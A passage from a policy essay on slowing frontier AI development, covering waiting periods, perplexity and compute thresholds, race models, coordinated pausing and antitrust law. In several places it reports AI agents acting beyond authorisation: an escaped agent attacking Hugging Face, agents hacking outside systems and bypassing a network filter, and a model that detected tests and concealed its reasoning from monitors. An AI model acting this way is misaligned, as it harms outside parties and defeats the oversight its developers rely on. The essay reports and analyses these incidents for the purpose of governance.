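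Amodei answers the general objection by saying that laws take time and AI is moving quickly. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". Voluntary access also helps evaluators build skills they will need under a law. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants for a verifier's licence would have to submit a plan covering their methods, benchmarks and staff qualifications. The organisations already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are best able to write such a plan. Legislators can also learn from these organisations' disputes over redactions and staff interviews which rights of access a law has to spell out.

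This is a good reason to continue the voluntary work while Congress deliberates, but it does not answer Karpf's main point that an evaluator may become very skilled and still be unable to make a company act on its findings. Later law may also end up requiring no more than companies already do voluntarily. The accord suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", and AI Central fears that the companies would then have written their own rules.

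### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The new Congress will be more favourable to AI safety rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and that four in five Americans want such rules even if they slow development. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks they can probably get them, since Hawley and several other Republicans already favour action.

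Trump's veto is the larger obstacle. He opposes binding regulation, and ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" after meeting them in September. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives than the Democrats have. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win those votes without weakening the rules until they are of little use.

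He thinks smaller measures with bipartisan support have a better chance, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and a requirement to secure models against theft before training stronger ones. Supporters of the theft rule may care more about China than about pacing, but it could delay a training run at a company with poor security. Congress could also attach provisions to must-pass bills, which are harder to veto. A general power to block unsafe models looks much less likely before 2029, unless another incident changes the minds of Trump or many Republicans in Congress.

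## Two proposed speed limits: a waiting period and capability thresholds

If Congress ever gives an official the power to halt a model, it will also have to decide when that power applies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a rule on 30 November 2026, a few hours apart. Dario Amodei wants a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want capability thresholds that no developer may cross until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. A waiting period slows every round of development a little, while a threshold has no effect until a model approaches it and then stops further progress.

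### Fourteen days now, 60 to 90 by law

The waiting period is the fourth of Amodei's five principles for legislation, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. According to Mynavi News, the trial covers models that advance the state of the art, and the 14 days start when training ends. During the wait, staff may not use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has judged it safe to use internally.

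Amodei suggests a legislated waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article from Freedom Bunker, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

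The wait is also supposed to give people time to study a model before it shapes the next one. A 14-day wait includes ten business days, half the time outside evaluators often need. A 60-day wait includes about 42, enough for a full evaluation and some follow-up.

### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose a developer would need D days to build its next model without the new one's help. It still has its older models, so D includes whatever they contribute. Suppose also that the new model makes research s times as fast once staff may use it. With a wait of w days, the next model takes

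w + (D − w)/s

days. The table gives illustrative results for D = 180, with 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | No wait | 14 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 150 days | 152.3 days | 162.5 days |
| 2 | 90 days | 97 days | 127.5 days |
| 10 | 18 days | 30.6 days | 85.5 days |

The wait adds w × (1 − 1/s) days, which is a sixth of its length when s is 1.2 and nine-tenths when s is 10. However fast the new model is, the total in this example cannot fall below w. With a tenfold speed-up, a developer could get through about 20 generations of model a year with no wait, 12 with a 14-day wait and 4 with a 75-day wait. (Real training runs take too long for 20 to be realistic.)

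The rule therefore causes little delay while AI gives moderate help, but matters a lot if AI starts doing most of the work. Anthropic is probably near the top of the table today. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic covers about a year and several models, so each new model probably adds less than that. If s is 1.2, the trial delays each generation by about two days, so a developer gets some protection while giving up very little.

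Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are "too fast" and would let progress accelerate dramatically, Common Dreams reports. His concern holds in the example, where a developer that now needs 150 days per model would need 85.5 days with a tenfold speed-up and a 75-day wait, making it about 1.75 times as fast.

The formula also overstates the effect of the waiting period, because it holds only if D is longer than w. If older models became good enough to build a successor in 40 days, the successor would arrive while the new model was still waiting. Companies also develop several models at once. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If a developer finished a model every ten days, then after the first 75 days a model would complete its wait every ten days. The wait would delay each model but would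 not limit how often new models appear. The delay would still be useful, since no model's improvements could feed into the next round of development in less than 75 days, but a law meant to cap the overall pace would need more than a waiting period.

### New models, safety work and use

Anthropic can settle unclear cases in its own trial as they arise, but a law would need definitions.

The term "new model" is hard to define because developers update their models every few weeks. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least five points higher on a capability index than the one before it. A company could train a series of models, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, so that two four-point steps would trigger the rule.

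The end of training is just as easy to manipulate. A checkpoint saved a week before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and a developer could use it while the run continued. Starting the waiting period when any version of the model passes the capability trigger would prevent this.

A wait that applied only to models ahead of every competitor's would also hurt the leader most. A rival three months behind could use its new model immediately because it had only caught up. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 75-day wait could erase most of a lead. Some of his critics suspect that Anthropic wants to erase its competitors' leads this way. The rule would be fairer if it applied to each frontier developer's best model, even if that model didn't lead the industry.

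The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a wait that stopped safety research would defeat its own purpose. But the same work often improves both safety and capability. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. Using a new model to help remove tasks that reward cheating would make its successor more honest and probably better at solving real problems. A narrower exemption could cover attacking the new model to find its weaknesses, fixing security flaws and studying how the model behaves, but exclude anything used to train the next one.

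The definition of "use" has to cover more than agents writing training code. A new model can also improve its successor by scoring the successor's answers or writing text for it to learn from. An engineer might ask it to speed up a data pipeline that every project shares. If the model goes on sale in its second week, a rival can use it for research too, unless the law also binds buyers or delays the release.

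An auditor can tell from computer logs who ran a model more reliably than why they ran it. Compliance is therefore easier to check if the developer keeps the model on machines that only safety and security staff can reach. Anthropic has begun to require restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and METR's team at Anthropic could in principle inspect the access records. No organisation embedded at OpenAI has the job of making such checks. A developer could still cheat by copying the model to another cluster, and an auditor could rule this out only with a full account of the company's computing.

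Anthropic can also end its trial at any time. It told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Who decides on an extension?

If an agency could extend the waiting period indefinitely, it could turn the wait into a pause, one model at a time. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because Amodei wants authorities to follow a clear procedure before they block a model. Still, an understaffed agency could always justify an extension by pointing out it had not finished its work.

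Congress could limit extensions of the waiting period much as the FRONTIER Act limits suspension orders, which the Commerce Secretary can renew only with a new finding. It could allow extensions of 30 days at a time and require the agency to name the unanswered question about the model each time.

### Amodei's fifth principle

Under the fifth principle, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability if its safety and security did not match that level. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes this as tying the pace of development to progress on safeguards. A developer with good safeguards could continue immediately, while one without them might have to stop for much longer than 90 days.

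Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would go on taking the same risks "with a stamp of approval". This uncertainty is a serious problem for any threshold, and it is worse when models can recognise that they are being tested. But it is a stronger argument for wide safety margins, and perhaps a complete halt, than for leaving the decision to developers, who can't reliably judge the danger either.

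Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He points out that the only federal bill the company has backed, an industry draft from October, would let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is much narrower than Amodei's fifth principle.

Anthropic prefers capability tests as a basis for limits but has not named a specific measure, thezvi notes. OpenAI has named one.

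### OpenAI's measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Suppose a model gives the four tokens (fragments) of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. Choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time would give the same perplexity.

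OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which would be about 1.04 here. It measures its models before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
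|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that most benchmarks are useful for only a few generations of models, while perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2. He also worries that AI could discover much better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and that progress on monitoring would not keep up. A perplexity limit would apply to the resulting model whether people or AI had done the research.

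He wants the industry to set a first limit and state what developers must achieve before they go past it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date. A limit just above 0.70 would fit his argument, but he does not propose it.

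Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's post. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it alongside other evaluations. They also want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Those limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

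Perplexity is poorly suited to that comparison. People are already worse than language models at guessing the next token, so a score of 0.70 can place a model relative to other models but can't indicate how far it exceeds human intelligence. InfoCom reports that the post also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Monitorability as the first condition

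Monitorability is how reliably people or other systems can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is more monitorable if it writes down its plan to cheat than if it leaves the plan out. Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

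There are good reasons to start there. OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring. Its containment failed in July. Behavioural tests are also becoming less informative. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Astra recognised that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. A developer that cannot trust good behaviour in tests and can no longer follow the model's reasoning has little evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

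Researchers can also measure monitorability, at least roughly, by inducing a model to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor detects it. If agents misbehave in 1,000 out of a million tasks, a monitor that catches 98% of cases misses 20, and one that catches 80% misses 200. A standard could set a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of false alarms.

Planted misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. A developer might also train a model until its reasoning no longer triggered the monitor, which could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. The final check would therefore need monitors and scenarios that were not used in training. Even a good monitor helps only if staff act on its alarms, which OpenAI's staff did not always do before the July attack.

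### Can companies compare their scores?

Pachocki concedes that developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores can't be compared directly. Even on identical text, scores depend on how a model divides words into tokens. For example, one model might treat "unbelievable" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/16, while another divides it into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their per-token perplexities are 16 and 2.

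Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests instead reporting bits per byte, a model's total uncertainty divided by the length of the text. In this example, both models need four bits for 12 letters, or a third of a bit per letter. Microsoft has also shown that cooperation can solve the problem in some cases. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code, dividing the text in the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

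thezvi thinks scores need not be comparable across companies at first, because the trend within each company's own models is informative. That is enough for watching progress, but a common limit needs a common scale. OpenAI's code would also be an odd choice for one, since it favours models trained on similar programming. A neutral body could instead commission new text in many fields and keep it secret.

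### Progress that perplexity misses

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. As thezvi points out, perplexity on OpenAI's own graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI went from a chatbot to agents that could complete long programming tasks. A perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

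This is the most damaging objection, because much of the recent danger comes from agents that developers have improved through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's answer is to use other evaluations as well. But those evaluations would have to catch most of the progress made after pretraining, and Pachocki expects tests of this kind to become outdated quickly.

He also admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knew beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would appear at a perplexity of 0.76, so nobody can place a limit just before a particular danger. The link between perplexity and mathematical ability may also be weaker than it looks in the table. As thezvi notes, both improved over time, along with nearly everything else about the models, so the lower perplexity may not have caused the breakthroughs.

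Finally, he concedes that small improvements in the score would go with large gains in ability as models approach the lowest possible score. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.85 removes 19% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38%. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability, so later steps should be smaller.

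### Verifying the scores

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because those values depend on the company's internal code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. He wants Anthropic to publish its own scores, though he recognises that securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

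Verification would become much more important once a limit existed. Today a developer has reason to report a low perplexity, because it shows technical strength. Under a limit, a developer close to the threshold would want to report a high one, which is easy to fake. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69. A developer could add a step that flattens the model's predictions so that the correct token gets 0.4, which would raise the log-perplexity to 0.92, about the same as GPT-4's. The underlying model would be unchanged, and staff could remove the step in a moment.

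An auditor would therefore have to run the test on the real base model, with access to its raw probabilities. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company went on to develop this same model and had no better one elsewhere.

### Limits on training compute

A cap on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an older idea and in some ways easier to apply. A regulator can estimate a run's size before it starts, but the developer learns the exact perplexity only during the run. Large runs are also comparatively easy to detect. European and Californian law already uses operation counts to decide which developers have extra duties, and Congress could turn such a number into a cap.

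The main weakness of a compute cap is that better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. The efficiency of matching GPT-2 has improved 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would after three years allow models that would take about 17 times the capped amount of computing power to train today. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was growing inside the companies, which is usually secret. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers a limit on perplexity to one on compute. A better pretraining algorithm lowers a model's perplexity, so a perplexity limit accounts for the improvement automatically.

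| | Waiting period | Perplexity threshold | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon a new model can help build the next | The quality of a pretrained model | The size of a training run |
| When a developer must stop | After each qualifying model, for a fixed time | At the threshold, until it meets the conditions | Before a run exceeds the cap |
| What an inspector checks | Who used the model, and for what | The base model's score on a common text | Chips, electricity and computing records |
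| Main gap | Older models can continue the research | Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Better algorithms |

Fist and Khan instead propose limiting the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, adds that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies. A waiting period that only Anthropic observes does not meet that condition, though the disadvantage is small at 14 days.

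These limits would probably work better together. Regulators could use compute to decide which training runs to inspect, then have an auditor measure the resulting model's perplexity. If it improved enough over the last model subject to a waiting period, a new waiting period would begin. This rule would also give "new model" a workable definition. Regulators would still need separate capability tests for models that improve after pretraining. Otherwise, a developer could make the same base model far more capable through reinforcement learning and never have to wait.

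## Slowing alone and slowing together

No law yet imposes a waiting period or a capability threshold, so developers that slowed down in 2026 did so by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once while their rivals kept releasing models.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of the month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links it to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI stopped again in late September. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had moved the pretraining of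 its next frontier model from November to January.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July attack | Models broke into outside systems during tests | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No incident, but a higher safety and security standard |
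| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Riskier reinforcement learning environments and outside hacking tests | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Public release, planned for October | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| Length | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks | No end date announced | Indefinite | At least six weeks |
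| Stated use of the time | Stronger controls | Security, reliability and privacy work | Safety and security work | None reported | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
| Outside verification | Outsiders studied the attack, not the pause | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Rivals' releases around then | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 models |

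Press Trust of India attributed the September pause to the chatbot episode, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Competitors don't seem to have waited. In mid-August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited near-weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with limited access, on 30 September, then made four Gemini 4 releases in October and November.

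The pauses hardly interrupted the two companies' product releases either. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. A company can still sell models it has already trained while it delays training new ones, so a pretraining delay would affect releases months later, when the next model arrives late.

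In August, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is now moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures are self-reported, but they describe a more useful pause than simply leaving chips idle.

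It is harder to tell how much time the companies gave up. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's staff, who were inside the company from August to October, may also have been able to see the original schedule. But a company can choose a planned date it is likely to miss anyway, and an evaluator would need to have followed the schedule for months to notice.

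Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in such a close race. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half of its lead. Investors did not seem to mind, as the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

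Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, as Transformer reported at the time. The change has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the world may be no safer and that developer loses its influence. A strict pledge also tempts a company to declare its safeguards adequate. However, the condition of a significant lead will rarely be met when the leading developers are a few months apart. The delays later that year show that Anthropic will still slow down without the pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

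### Why each company prefers to race

A simple game shows why companies find it hard to slow down alone. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

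Now suppose that an inspector catches a racing company with probability q, and that the company then pays a penalty F. Racing costs it qF on average. Against a pacing rival, racing is worth 4 − qF and pacing 3. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 1 − qF and pacing 0. In both cases pacing is at least as good once

qF ≥ 1.

The 1 stands for what a company gains by racing. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least twice that gain, and if they catch a tenth, at least ten times. For example, if six months of secret racing are worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would need to be at least $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act's fine for breaking a suspension order is $10 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 180 days, so its prison terms might deter executives more than the fine would.

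Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a company that is pacing. If they do so with probability r, the company's expected fine is rF, and the condition becomes (q − r)F ≥ 1. Even a huge fine can't make up for a test that accuses honest and dishonest companies about equally often.

Developers also face the same choice with every new generation of models, which can help sustain pacing. Suppose each paces until the other cheats, then races forever. Pacing earns 3 in every round, while cheating earns 4 once and 1 in each later round. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, pacing is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Pacing is then at least as good when d is at least 1/3, even without fines. But this works only if rivals can see the cheating and later rounds matter to the developer. They would not matter to one that expects its next model to give it a permanent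 lead.

The game also treats safety as all or nothing and puts both companies in the same position. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

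Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead by L. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − L. Winning would then be worth nearly s − L to the follower, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower gains by cutting safety that far if s − L is larger than (1 − e)s, which means s is larger than L/e. L/e is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the level rises to 0.5.

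Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and that it also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This last finding complicates OpenAI's proposal that developers publish their perplexity scores, because a company that knows it is only slightly behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. However, teams in the model cannot promise a level of safety that others can check, whereas embedded evaluators are meant to make such promises credible.

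*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that would make companies more likely to cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, large gains when everyone does, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits the others, and heavy losses when nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to 3, 0, 4 and 1 in the table above.

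Changing a single payoff can change which choice is best for each company. If lawsuits and lost customers reduced the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, each company would prefer to pace as long as it trusted the other to do so. If instead both racing meant a likely catastrophe, with a payoff of −1, a company would do better to back off when the other was determined to race. Each would then have a dangerous incentive to convince the other that it would never slow down.

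Amodei thinks acting responsibly alone brings more benefit than pessimists assume. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Such copying is plausible for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report, but less likely for months of delay. The pauses of 2026 fit that view, since the rivals kept releasing models.

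Mark Zuckerberg also thinks careless developers will lose sales because customers will not buy dangerous products, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That argument covers harm to customers, but an escaped agent may harm others instead, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

### Coordinated pausing

A joint pause need not be permanent or cover everything. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that a failed safety test at one developer should trigger a pause at all of them. They set out five steps:

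1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
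5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each did something like steps 2, 4 and 5, but without step 3, under which other developers would have had to check whether they had a similar model and stop work on it if they did.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority.

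| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody in particular, since results are public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
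| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest to start and the worst of the four. A pausing agreement is better, but a company could break it and pay the fine, so the agreement would work only if the fine met the condition on qF. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. One team would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company. They doubt that developers would readily agree to this, because the team would also hold enormous power over companies that might lose billions of dollars from a pause.

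Alaga and Schuett's scheme does not define what counts as failing, or how similar two models must be for a failure by one to halt the other. If several auditors used different tests, a company that was behind might welcome a failure, since a general pause would let it catch up. The scheme also requires developers to keep control of their models after release, so participants could not let people download their frontier models. The trigger is a dangerous capability, but the incidents of 2026 mostly involved misbehaviour. Alaga and Schuett note that alignment tests could also serve as a trigger, which would suit those incidents better.

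They saw competition law as a major obstacle. They imagined that developers might avoid this obstacle if each signed a separate contract with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, though they stressed that they are not antitrust experts. This is probably too optimistic. US courts can treat parallel contracts with a middleman as one agreement among rivals if each rival signs because it knows the others will. Apple lost a case over e-book prices in 2015 on roughly this ground.

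### What US law allows

The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts apply one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are normally illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. For other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. A pacing agreement would almost certainly fail the first test, so its legality depends largely on which one a court applies.

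A promise among competitors to slow down resembles a limit on output, and a good motive may not make it legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's premise that competition prevents companies from taking enough time for safety is uncomfortably close to that argument.

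Joint safety work is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight distinguishes a promise to slow down together from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by how they framed the idea. He said they could have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

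David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine lets companies accept a restriction that is necessary for a legitimate joint project. Suppose three developers build a shared system for monitoring agents and agree not to run more capable agents until it works. A court might weigh the benefits of the delay if the project requires it, but if they could build the same system without the delay, it looks like a separate agreement to limit output.

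Exchanging information has similar limits. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences. Discussing capabilities, release dates and training budgets is riskier, because companies compete on those. A developer can publish its perplexity score on its own initiative, but an agreement among several developers not to go beyond a certain score is legally much riskier.

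The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps a little. It guarantees joint research projects the more lenient antitrust test and can spare them triple damages. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

A government limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem that a private one raises. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, and US law generally lets them lobby for one even if it would reduce competition. A government limit would also be better enforced.

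### What officials said in 2026

US companies have lacked general guidance on cooperation between competitors since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the old guidelines. In February 2026 the Department of Justice and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should contain. CEI, a free-market research group, urged the agencies to cover AI safety and security. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

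Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but would still take action against unlawful collaboration, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports. Officials became more sceptical after Amodei's September essay, in which he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chair Ferguson gives his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

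By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver covering only conversations between the companies.

Two former officials who were tough on technology companies, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also see no need for an exemption. Kanter says antitrust law already permits legitimate work on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that developers have more room to coordinate than the dispute over a waiver suggests. These views are reassuring for safety research, but they barely address an agreement to limit the pace of development. Ferguson's and Kanter's remarks suggest they would treat such an agreement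 as a cartel.

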